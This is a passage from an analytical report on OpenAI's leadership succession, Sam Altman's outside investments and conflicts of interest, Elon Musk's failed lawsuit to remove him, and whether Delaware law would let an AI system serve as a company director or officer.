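He also has a problem with the staff. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he withdrew his support after a backlash. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe the politics inside the company. He could still become chief executive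 despite having had to give way to employees, but after 2023 the board has good reason to ask whether they would accept him.

Field could imagine Brockman as chief executive within two years, with Altman moving up to chairman, but she thought it would take something serious, such as a disappointing listing or a public scandal. She said Altman "really likes being in charge" and would resist being replaced. Her view is hard to square with his promise to Forbes that he would never stand in the way of an AI successor, though he may be more willing to give up the job to a system that does not exist yet than to a colleague who could take it now.

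Brockman's rise also makes an AI handover less likely in the near term. If he took over, OpenAI would have a chief executive who had never publicly promised to step aside for an AI model and who, according to Altman, shares Altman's later doubts about giving AI control.

### No published plan

OpenAI has not published a succession plan for an emergency or for the long term. *Our structure* describes how directors get their seats but does not cover what happens when the chief executive leaves. OpenAI's commitments to California and Delaware don't require a plan either.

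The directors may well have a private succession plan. Boards often keep the candidates' names confidential, because a named heir can become a rival to the chief executive, and the candidates who lose tend to leave. But a board can still publish its procedure, such as who takes over in the first 24 hours, which committee runs the search and how often the directors review the candidates. OpenAI has not done that, even though its board had to improvise two interim appointments in 2023.

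Besides Brockman, the board could choose Sarah Friar, the finance chief, who ran the listed social network Nextdoor before she joined OpenAI, or Jakub Pachocki, who leads the research. It could also look outside, as it did with Shear, though an outsider would need the staff's support much sooner than Shear got it.

### Why a stock market listing would put pressure on the board

OpenAI could keep its plans secret more easily while it was privately held. Its planned share sale could value it at $1 trillion, but in September 2026 Altman ruled out a listing that year (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said OpenAI first had work to do on safety, alignment, and how the industry and governments could cooperate. Parekh expected the listing in 2027.

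In the same interview, Altman defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure". He said the company had put up with it because it needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its business or shareholders. Delaying the listing was one such decision, and it cost OpenAI fairly little because the company could still raise money privately. Public investors would want to know what more costly decisions might follow, and who would make them if Altman left.

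A company can suddenly need a new chief executive, as Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, did in November 2026. Jensen Huang, who had led it for 33 years, resigned with immediate effect. The board had an interim replacement ready, Colette Kress, who had been finance chief since 2013. The shares still fell by between 12 and 14 percent at the opening before recovering to a loss of about 4 percent by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). The circumstances of Huang's exit probably caused some of that fall, so it is a poor measure of one chief executive's value. But investors were still worried about who would lead Nvidia next, even though an experienced insider was available within hours.

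OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so there would be no public sell-off if Altman left today. Private investors can apply pressure, as Thrive did in 2023, but they are relatively few and can negotiate with the board privately. After a listing, thousands of funds could sell within minutes. The prospectus would have to set out the main risks to the business, and companies closely identified with a founder routinely include the founder's departure among them. Investors who read that warning tend to ask what the board has done about it.

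The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to adopt governance guidelines that cover succession, including in an emergency, while Nasdaq has no equivalent rule. California's memorandum already requires the Group to have governance guidelines, and the Group needs the Foundation's written approval to amend them. If the Group lists on the New York Stock Exchange, the Foundation could therefore have to approve a succession policy even if its directors would rather not set one.

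OpenAI's new shareholders would also lack the usual remedy for a badly handled succession. Shareholders in most listed companies can vote against the directors responsible, but at OpenAI the Foundation alone would appoint replacement directors. Investors would have their best chance to influence succession plans before the sale, when they could offer a lower price or decline to buy. They would therefore be more likely to insist on a credible successor in advance.

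An unspecified future AI model would not satisfy them, because they could not examine its record or be sure it would exist when the company needed it. If OpenAI goes public in 2027, its board will probably have to choose a human successor before the earliest date Altman has suggested for an AI able to do the job.

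## Altman's interests outside OpenAI

Altman told Forbes in February 2026 that he has no major professional ambitions outside OpenAI. "The things I really wanted to accomplish, I've mostly accomplished," he said, as quoted by Agarwal, and he felt he was now "playing for bonus points". He said he might make an exception for any entirely new kinds of work that emerge after AGI.

That exception could matter for a handover, because an AI system fit to run OpenAI would probably arrive around the same time as the new kinds of work. Altman told Forbes that, for now, no other job tempted him.

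Some of Altman's interests outside OpenAI are private and harmless. Briefly's *Sam Altman says he would be ashamed if OpenAI weren't the first*, a summary of a Business Insider story, mentions a farm where he drove tractors before ChatGPT took up his time, and where he expects to spend part of the next stage of his life. His investments are harder to separate from his job, because several of the companies he has invested in do business with OpenAI.

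### What he owns

Forbes put the number of Altman's personal investments at more than 400. The figure seems to be his own. The Wall Street Journal attributed it to him in a 2024 investigation, *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*, and said it included companies backed by his venture funds. The Journal valued the holdings he controlled at $2.8 billion or more in early 2024, and noted that much of the portfolio was not widely known.

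Forbes estimated Altman's wealth at $3 billion in February 2026. By 12 May its estimate was about $3.5 billion, all of it from stakes outside OpenAI, according to QOSHE's *Republicans Investigate Sam Altman’s Personal Investments For Conflicts Of Interest* (2026). A day later Reuters gave Forbes's figure as $4 billion. Most of the companies he has stakes in are private, so their value between funding rounds is partly guesswork.

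Altman is only an investor in most of these companies, but he has been more involved in a few. He co-founded Tools for Humanity, which scans people's irises to prove they are human, and Merge Labs, which is trying to connect brains to computers. He was an early backer of Retro Biosciences, which works on drugs against ageing. He chaired Oklo, a designer of small nuclear reactors, until April 2025, and sat on the board of the fusion company Helion until March 2026. Nuclear power clearly interests him personally as well as financially. Forbes' *Sam Altman Explains Our AI Future* (2026) opens with the rod of depleted uranium on his desk, which he checked with a Geiger counter to reassure his visitor.

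### The companies that deal with OpenAI

In May 2026 Elon Musk's lawyer showed a court in Oakland a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had invested. His remaining stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). These five show how much the conflicts vary in size:

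| Company | Business | Altman's stake, end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | Nuclear fusion | $1.7 billion | Agreement in 2024 on future electricity; talks on a larger deal in 2026 |
| Stripe | Payments | $633 million | Handles payments |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | Research partnership |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million | Computing deal worth $10 billion |
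| Reddit | Online forums | None; he had sold his shares | Content partnership in May 2024 |

The other four were the software makers Lattice and Software Applications, the device maker Humane and the drug developer Formation Bio. The list gave the value of his holdings at the end of 2025, before OpenAI invested in Merge Labs in January 2026.

The size of a contract is a poor guide to how much Altman gains from it. Cerebras won $10 billion of business, but his stake in the company was tiny by his standards. Even if the stake has since grown more than sixfold, as 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026) claims, it would be worth only about $20 million. His stake in Helion matters more, because it made up a large part of his fortune and OpenAI's support could change its value enormously.

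Helion is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant and has no revenue. Altman first invested in the company in 2015 and added $375 million in 2021. Investors valued it at $5.4 billion in January 2025, in a funding round that Altman joined. *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line* (Jin and Clark, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Altman asked the Japanese investor SoftBank to join the round while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI.

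He later proposed that OpenAI, which paid him a salary of $66,000 in 2024, invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion. At that valuation, his $1.7 billion stake would have been worth around $11 billion on paper, before allowing for any new shares. The gain would have been more than twice Forbes's estimate of his net worth that spring.

OpenAI refused to make the investment. But it obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion used that deal to attract other investors, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026). Fifty gigawatts is roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* (2026) reports that the terms under discussion in March would have guaranteed OpenAI an eighth of Helion's production,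 starting with 5 gigawatts by 2030.

A famous customer can raise a start-up's value before it has delivered anything. In June, Thrive Capital, the OpenAI investor that had pressed for Altman's return in 2023, bought into Helion at a valuation of $15.5 billion, making Altman's stake worth at least $4.1 billion. These figures should be read with some caution because they come from 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet whose headline calls OpenAI his private cash machine. If they are right, Altman gained more than $2 billion on paper within six months, even though OpenAI had turned down his proposal.

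He also sought OpenAI's backing for Stoke Space, a rocket company in which he holds shares through his family office, Hydrazine. Both proposals were awkwardly timed, because OpenAI had recently told its employees to cut back on side projects.

### How OpenAI handles the conflicts

OpenAI's main safeguard is Altman's recusal from decisions in which he has a financial interest. He testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their 2024 agreement, and that he did not sign it. He said that the board approved the final terms of the Reddit partnership and that other people were in the room with him. Musk's lawyer thought he had an "obvious conflict" in leading the Reddit negotiations at all.

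When he left Helion's board, Altman said that holding roles at both Helion and OpenAI had become untenable. He kept his financial interest in Helion and promised to stay out of any negotiations between the companies, as Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026) reports.

Recusal works reasonably well when a deal comes from elsewhere in the company, but much less well when the chief executive suggested it. Altman testified that he had asked OpenAI's board to look at working with Helion in late 2022 and had vouched for it as a good deal, so everyone in the room already knew what he wanted when he recused himself.

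The people who would decide in Altman's place also work for him. The House Oversight Committee (2026), in a letter asking Altman for documents, cited reporting that his Helion proposal "unnerved" some employees, who avoided the Slack channel set up to discuss it because they feared their messages might end up in court. The letter also cited evidence from Musk's lawsuit that Brockman, Altman's most likely stand-in, holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. Those investments could give Brockman some of the same conflicts of interest as Altman.

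OpenAI's refusal to invest in Helion is the best evidence on the other side, because Altman wanted the deal and stood to make billions from it. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company refused because of its rules or because a few people objected loudly enough. The board that took over after Altman's return in 2023 created an audit committee to review conflicts of interest and strengthened the company's policy on them, but Jin and Clark report that it never disclosed the details. Wieder reports in *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* that the board did not disclose the committee's findings either.

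Boards of listed companies usually avoid the problem by barring top executives from large outside stakes and paying them in the company's own shares. OpenAI has done neither with Altman, and its planned listing has drawn politicians' attention to that. The House committee asked for a briefing and documents by 22 May 2026. Republican attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, to examine the matter. Reuters listed ten of them, while The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* counted six. The attorneys general were worried about state pension funds and about small investors, who would own OpenAI automatically through index funds. These requests do not establish that Altman did anything wrong.

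### Why he has no shares in OpenAI

Altman has explained his lack of equity in OpenAI differently over the years, although his holding has barely changed. At a Senate hearing in 2023 he said, "I'm doing this because I love it." When Forbes asked him in early 2026, he admitted he had no good answer and joked that he should perhaps take a stake so people would stop asking. Stellar Moments reports that he knew his lack of equity encouraged conspiracy theories.

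In a Vanity Fair interview recorded in September and published in October 2026, Altman called his decision not to take stock in OpenAI a mistake. He seems to have thought that owning nothing would make people trust him more, but he found that it was a "big trust-destroying thing". He still held no direct equity, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Dina (2026) relays these remarks in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*.

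His regret makes some sense, because people understand a founder who gets rich when his company does well. When a billionaire runs one of the world's most valuable companies for $66,000 a year, they wonder what else he gets out of it. In Altman's case, the court list gives part of the answer.

### Whether owning nothing makes it easier to leave

A chief executive without shares might give up the job more readily, since he has less to lose. Altman would lose a small salary but no unvested stock. He could also recommend a slower or less profitable course without losing money on OpenAI shares. *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Altman told Fortune he would be willing to make a decision "extremely against your financial interest" if humanity's good required it, and that this was "not a hard decision".

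Shares do not usually give a founder a reason to stay in the job, because he keeps the ones he has already earned when he leaves and profits if his successor does better than he did. A founder who owned a tenth of OpenAI would have a strong financial reason to welcome an AI chief executive that really was better than him. Altman has almost no such reason, because what he gets from OpenAI comes mostly from running it.

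When Vanity Fair asked Sam Altman whether he ran OpenAI for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true" than money. He called the job the most interesting and most impactful in the world, and said he wanted to leave a mark. All of that would go to his successor, and he would be much harder to compensate for the loss than someone who works for money.

His investments may give him a second reason to stay. As chief executive he can bring the fusion company Helion to the board's attention, and a successor might have no interest in fusion. He has also pledged start-up shares as collateral for a JPMorgan credit line, which he uses to invest in more companies. If the pledged shares lost value, he might have to find cash or sell, whereas an investor without debts could wait.

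The same holdings complicate his promise to slow down if safety requires it. Helion's future depends on very high demand for electricity, and much of that demand would come from AI data centres. Altman could therefore lose a good deal on Helion if AI development slowed, although he would lose nothing on OpenAI shares.

Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI removes one ordinary motive for putting profit first, but it is weak evidence that he would step aside. A board considering a handover would learn more from a full list of his holdings, including any that would gain from the choice of successor or from the contracts the successor inherited.

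### Y Combinator

Altman has left a powerful job once before, the presidency of Y Combinator, which he took in 2014. OpenAI began the following year as a side project and took up more and more of his time. According to Stellar Moments, the partners noticed he was neglecting Y Combinator and made him choose between the two, and he chose OpenAI. He left the presidency in March 2019.

Altman's critics say he was dismissed from Y Combinator. Al-Sibai's *This Apparently Wasn't the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired* relays a 2023 Washington Post report that Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, had fired him. In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that the partners had come to mistrust Altman and that Graham told colleagues, "Sam had been lying to us all the time." The magazine based this on interviews with several founders and partners and on documents from the period. The passage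 is reproduced in *Questions raised about OpenAI leader's trustworthiness*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Altman maintains that nobody fired him and that he did not resist leaving. Graham's public account supports him. Graham has written that "we didn't want him to leave, just to choose", and that the partners had no legal power to fire anyone and could only apply moral pressure. He has also said that Altman agreed immediately. But Graham has a large financial interest in OpenAI, so he is not a neutral witness. Feedbagel's *Undisclosed Financial Stake* summarises this objection. His interest might make him kinder to Altman in public than in private.

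The two sides disagree about honesty and about the word "fired", but they hardly dispute that Altman's attention was divided. He told Forbes that criticism of his lack of focus was "well-deserved". He kept both roles for more than three years, until other people made him give one up. That is a reason to doubt that he would notice on his own when his outside interests began to harm OpenAI, and for the board to set limits in advance.

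The episode is a mildly encouraging precedent for a handover. If Graham's public version is right, Altman gave up one of the most influential posts in Silicon Valley without resisting. But he left it for a job he wanted more, and he has told Forbes that there is now no job he wants more than his current one.

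## Musk's dispute with Altman over who controls OpenAI

Elon Musk has been trying for years to change who runs OpenAI, and in April 2026 he asked a federal court to remove Altman. Two months earlier, Altman had told Forbes it was "crazy" how much time Musk spent attacking the company. Agarwal quotes him as adding, "Their own house is on fire on these things consistently," referring to safety, which Musk has repeatedly accused OpenAI of treating carelessly.

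Musk co-founded OpenAI but has no seat on its board and no shares in it. Since 2024 he has tried a lawsuit and a takeover bid, so his campaign is a fair test of how much an outsider can influence the company's leadership.

### The safety records behind the insults

Lawsuits against OpenAI gave Musk new grounds to criticize the company in early 2026. Families and users had filed several, many in late 2025, alleging that ChatGPT lacked adequate safeguards and had contributed to mental health crises, suicides and violence. Two weeks before the Forbes profile, Musk told his followers on X not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT. Altman replied that almost a billion people used it, some of them in a fragile state, and brought up the deaths in crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot.

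In the published quotations Altman did not say what was on fire at Musk's AI company, xAI, but he most likely meant its chatbot, Grok. In July 2025 Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI had apologised. Around the turn of the year people used it to make sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations.

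The complaints against OpenAI allege more serious harm, but the plaintiffs still had to prove that ChatGPT caused it. Grok's posts were public, so their content needed no proof. Altman and Musk sell competing products, so both had a commercial reason to emphasize the other's failures.

### Who wanted control in 2017

Musk was OpenAI's most important early backer. He put in $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that building AGI would take far more computing power than donations could buy, and began to discuss a for-profit arm.

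According to emails that OpenAI published in 2024, Musk's terms were a majority of the shares, control of the board at the start and the job of chief executive. He told the others that his initial control would "change quickly", because he expected the board to grow to a dozen members or more.

Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, answered in September 2017 that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They accepted that he did not intend to keep that control, but feared he would change his mind once the company got close to AGI, when nobody could make him give it up.

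In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that they thought his stated reasons had changed. They also asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. The email is old and comes from a tense week, so it is only weak evidence against his later claim that he should be the most willing to hand over the job.

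Musk replied the same day that he had had enough. He told the others they could either start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying.

In January 2026, three months before the trial, OpenAI published more of the founders' notes from that period. According to OpenAI, Musk said he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it, and that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. When they discussed succession, he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI.

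The remark about his children comes from notes by people on the other side of the negotiation, and OpenAI chose which pages to publish while Musk was suing it. The remark was also made in conversation and was never a written term. Still, it fits the rest of the correspondence, in which the founders worried less about Musk's first years in charge than about how his control would end. Directors who were not sure they could dismiss an AI chief executive would have the same worry.

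Early in 2018 Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, instead. The others refused, and he left the board that February. He said he was leaving because his work with OpenAI conflicted with Tesla's expansion into AI (Fortune, 2023). Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* attributes his exit to his failure to persuade OpenAI's other leaders. Both explanations are probably true. Tesla had already hired Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, to run its driving AI, so the conflict was real, but it would have mattered less to Musk if he had won control.

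### Musk's version

Musk says the dispute is about a broken promise. According to *Sam Altman is ‘perverting’ OpenAI’s mission, Elon Musk claims in lawsuit* (Chan, Beaty and O'Brien, 2024), he said in his first lawsuit that when he bankrolled OpenAI, he secured an agreement to keep it a nonprofit working for the public. The 2017 talks contradict this less clearly than OpenAI suggests, because a donor can propose a new arrangement, fail to get it and still expect the old one to hold. Musk had offered the others a choice between the two, and Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

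Brockman's private journal is stronger evidence for Musk than any email. In late 2017 Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting the company without Musk. He also worried that a public commitment to the nonprofit would be a lie if they converted it a few months later. OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers quoted the journal selectively. Even so, the entries show that Brockman saw the moral problem with converting well before OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019.

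Musk also had support from people who, unlike him, had no rival company to promote. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to hear their view that OpenAI was abandoning its nonprofit roots.

Musk's account is weakest on control. He objects that Altman and Brockman turned a charity into a business that they run, but in 2017 he proposed a business with himself as chief executive and majority owner. He could answer that he made the proposal openly and was paying most of the bills. That is a fair point about honesty, but neither fact would have made his control easier to check.

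### From the first lawsuit to the takeover bid

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case that June and filed a broader one in federal court in August. He originally made 26 claims. Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble OpenAI to benefit his own AI company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered about $97 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The directors refused the offer, but if they had accepted, Musk could have chosen the next chief executive. Musk's lawyers told the court he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI stopped its conversion and remained a charity.

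OpenAI countersued, calling the offer a sham meant to scare off other investors. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims go ahead, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). The failed bid showed that money alone could not buy control of OpenAI, because the nonprofit's directors did not answer to shareholders.

The judge narrowed Musk's case as well. She refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the lawsuit was pending. She also dismissed his derivative claims, which are brought on an organisation's behalf, because he had no legal standing to sue for the nonprofit.

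In January 2026 the judge sent the remaining claims to trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she found the evidence unclear but refused to dismiss the accusation that OpenAI had broken a promise to operate as a charitable trust. OpenAI called the lawsuit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment.

### The request to remove Altman

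Until three weeks before the trial, Musk was seeking money for himself, most of which would have come from the charity he said he was defending. In his January court papers, he put the wrongful gains of OpenAI and Microsoft at between $79 billion and $134 billion, IBTimes UK reports, or roughly 2,000 to 3,500 times what he had given. His expert calculated OpenAI's part by multiplying the current value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that the expert credited to Musk's contributions.

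On 7 April Musk said he now wanted any money to go to the nonprofit. In *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026) his lawyers added a request for an order removing Altman from the nonprofit's board and removing both Altman and Brockman as officers of the for-profit. They argued that courts commonly remove a charity's officers and directors who fail to carry out its public mission.

OpenAI (2026) replied three days later with a court filing that called the new demands a "legal ambush".

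| Musk's demand | What it would have changed | OpenAI's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Altman as a director and Altman and Brockman as officers | OpenAI would have lost its chief executive and his likeliest stand-in together | California law does not let a former donor ask for this, and he had never asked before |
| Return the wrongful gains to the nonprofit | The charity would have received money from the other defendants | This was a claim on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had already said he could not bring |
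| Hold OpenAI permanently to its founding commitments | A judge could have reviewed product releases, fundraising and corporate deals that touched on them | No court could manage this, and it would displace the attorneys general |
| Undo the restructuring of October 2025 | The present arrangement between the Foundation and the business would have ended | Both attorneys general had approved it, and Musk had not tried to stop it when it closed |

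According to Law360's *Musk Wants Altman Out, Not To Boost 'Himself Personally'* (2026), Musk also wanted Altman's equity and other personal financial benefits to go to the nonprofit, though Altman had almost no equity in OpenAI.

OpenAI's argument about removing directors is the part of the case most relevant to succession. Its lawyers cited section 5223 of the California Corporations Code, which lets only three parties ask a court to remove a nonprofit's director: another director, a minimum number of the organisation's members, or the attorney general. Musk was none of these. The attorney general had brought both of the cases that Musk's lawyers relied on.

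That argument has limits, because Section 5223 concerns directors and a chief executive is an officer. OpenAI's nonprofit is also a Delaware corporation, so it is debatable how far the Californian rule applies. But OpenAI was plainly right that Musk had made the demand late and without warning. At a hearing in March, his lawyer had confirmed to the judge that Musk sought the same remedy on all four of the claims then remaining.

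Musk's nonprofit expert, David Schizer, had made the demand to undo the restructuring harder to defend by testifying before the trial that his concern was with "earlier" restructurings, not the 2025 transaction. The testimony also hurt Musk because the older the wrong, the more likely it was that he had sued too late.

### The trial in Oakland

Jury selection began on 27 April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by then only two claims remained against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Musk accused them of breach of charitable trust, which means using gifts for something other than the charitable purpose they had promised, and of unjust enrichment, which means keeping benefits to which they had no right. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust.

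Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into a liability phase and, if Musk won that, a remedies phase. She limited the nine jurors to an advisory role, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). Even if the jury had sided with Musk, the judge would have had to agree that OpenAI was liable and then decide, after more argument, whether removing Altman as chief executive was a suitable remedy.

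Musk testified for three days. Under cross-examination he admitted that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train Grok, a practice called distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. He called it common in the industry. The admission supported OpenAI's portrayal of him as a competitor, though he could also have a real grievance as a donor.

The judge kept the dangers of AI largely out of the case. When Musk's lawyer asked what the computer scientist Stuart Russell could discuss as a witness, she ruled that existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or its future, was outside the scope of the trial. The court therefore would not decide whether Altman could be trusted with AGI, although Musk often presents the dispute in public as being about that question.

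Microsoft's Satya Nadella testified that Musk had never complained to him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment. This helped OpenAI, whose main defence was that Musk had waited too long to sue. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* explains that Musk had three years to sue, so OpenAI argued that he could not claim for any harm before August 2021.

Much of what Musk complained about happened before then. OpenAI created its for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote on Twitter that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, so it would have been hard for him to argue that he hadn't noticed.

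### A verdict about the calendar

On 18 May the jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not have to rule on the three weeks of evidence they had heard about OpenAI's founding, the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 and Brockman's journal.

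Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Local News Matters reports that the claim against Microsoft also failed, because a company cannot be liable for aiding a breach of trust when the claim for the breach itself has failed.

Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said that Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity and that the only open question was when. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He also called Gonzalez Rogers an activist who had used the jury as a "fig leaf".

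Musk is right that nobody ruled on the merits. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to the verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026). But his conclusion that the theft is beyond question does not follow, because the jurors did not find that a theft took place. Time limits also have a purpose in a case like this one, because employees, investors and two state governments had made large decisions assuming that OpenAI's structure was lawful. A donor who objects early does much less damage than one who objects after the company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

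An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the date when Musk knew enough to sue is mostly a question of fact. He would have a better chance of winning by showing that the judge made a legal error, for instance in her instructions to the jury on the time limit. If he won, he would probably get a new trial, and Altman would keep his job in the meantime unless the board removed him.

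### Other lawsuits, and an offer to cooperate

Musk's companies have continued the dispute in other courts. In June 2026 a San Francisco judge dismissed a claim that OpenAI had stolen xAI's trade secrets. She found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced former xAI engineer Xuechen Li to take them, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

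xAI's trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed twice, and OpenAI has asked the judge to make xAI pay $1 million towards its legal fees, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026). xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). This appeal is separate from the one Musk promised over the charity.

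A third case, in Texas, concerns Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. Musk's AI company, by then called SpaceXAI, settled with Apple but continued its antitrust claims against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. OpenAI could lose money or business in these two cases, but they do not concern who runs the company.

Altman and Musk have insulted each other in public for years. Lake (2024), in *Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘bully’ who enjoys getting into fights*, reported that Altman called Musk "a jerk" on a podcast in March 2023 and a bully in December 2024. In July 2026 Musk wrote that Altman had taken scamming to a new level, and Altman retorted that Musk was the one selling stock market investors on data centres in space.

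Altman used the word "bully" again in a Vanity Fair interview published in October 2026, saying that once in a while "you got to punch a bully back in the nose". *Sam Altman Says Elon Musk Is a ‘Bully’* (Welch, 2026) reports that he would "of course" still work with Musk. Altman thought AI companies had a "window" in which to join forces on safety. *奥特曼：马斯克是霸凌者 得敢于还击他* (凤凰网, 2026), citing Business Insider, reports that he also argued that hitting back made cooperation easier, because Musk respects only people who hit back. He added that he would not call himself a saint.

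There is some evidence that Musk and Altman can cooperate when they have to. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia all signed a safety agreement that the White House promoted. The companies agreed to some limits on themselves, a much smaller concession for Musk than accepting Altman's leadership of OpenAI would be.

### Who can challenge the choice of a chief executive

With Musk's case dismissed, OpenAI's two boards still decide whether to put an AI system in charge of the company. If Musk had won everything he asked for, a judge would have removed the chief executive, ended the arrangement under which the directors hold office, and kept the power to review the company's later actions. Putting an AI system in charge might then have needed a court's approval.

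Musk's case failed because he sued too late, and someone who wanted to stop such an appointment could avoid that by suing promptly. Standing would be harder to establish. The judge let Musk argue that OpenAI had misused his own gifts, but not that he could act for the nonprofit. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million on what he says were firm conditions, and few others could make a similar claim. A worried customer, a rival or a member of the public would have a weaker basis for standing than he did.

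The attorneys general of California and Delaware are in a much better position than Musk to object to an AI chief executive. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025 but kept his own powers over charities. OpenAI has since strengthened both states' position. To defeat Musk's demands, it told a federal court that both attorneys general have an "ongoing supervisory role" over the nonprofit, and that the attorney general is among the few who can seek a director's removal. OpenAI would find it awkward to disown those statements if either state objected.

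## Whether the law would let an AI system run a company

Delaware law, which governs OpenAI Group PBC, bars AI systems from serving as directors and probably from serving as chief executive. It does much less to stop an AI system from making a chief executive's decisions, as long as people hold the offices and are responsible for the results. OpenAI could therefore carry out much of the handover Altman described without a change in the law.

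### Who can be a director or an officer

Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person", meaning a human being. A company cannot avoid this rule by putting an AI system on a board committee, because only directors can serve on one. Its certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, can transfer the board's powers, but only to a "person or persons", who also take on the board's duties.

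Section 142 of Delaware's corporation law, which covers officers such as the chief executive, does not require them to be natural persons. A company can have whatever officers, titles and duties its bylaws or board provide for. The best argument that an officer need not be human is that Delaware's legislators wrote "natural person" into the section on directors but left it out of this one.

The rest of section 142 weakens that argument. It lets the "same person" hold several offices, has officers sign documents for the company, allows them to resign in writing, and leaves it to the bylaws to say how a vacancy is filled when an officer dies. California's statute also refers to the "same person". The lawyer Keith Bishop considered that statute in *Is There A President AI In Your Corporation's Future?* and thought that whether an AI could be an officer might depend on the wording of laws written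 long before anyone expected AI to run companies.

In law, "person" includes companies as well as human beings, but software is neither. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft bill on AI-run businesses. For the manager of such a business, it adds "an AI agent" to the state's general definition of a person, which would hardly be necessary if that definition already covered software.

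There is also a practical reason for requiring an officer to be a legal person, meaning someone or something that can hold rights and owe duties. Officers owe the company fiduciary duties of care and loyalty, and the company can sue them for breaching them. If OpenAI sued an AI system, it would be suing its own property, which has no money to pay damages. Software can sign a contract, but only as the company's tool.

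When they take the job, senior officers of Delaware companies consent to being sued in the state's courts. The blog post *Delaware Does And Doesn't Define Officer* discusses the statutory list of these officers, which includes the chief executive. A model cannot legally consent to anything. No Delaware court has yet ruled on a non-human officer, so a board that appointed one would make its company the test case.

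### Who would pay for a failed contract

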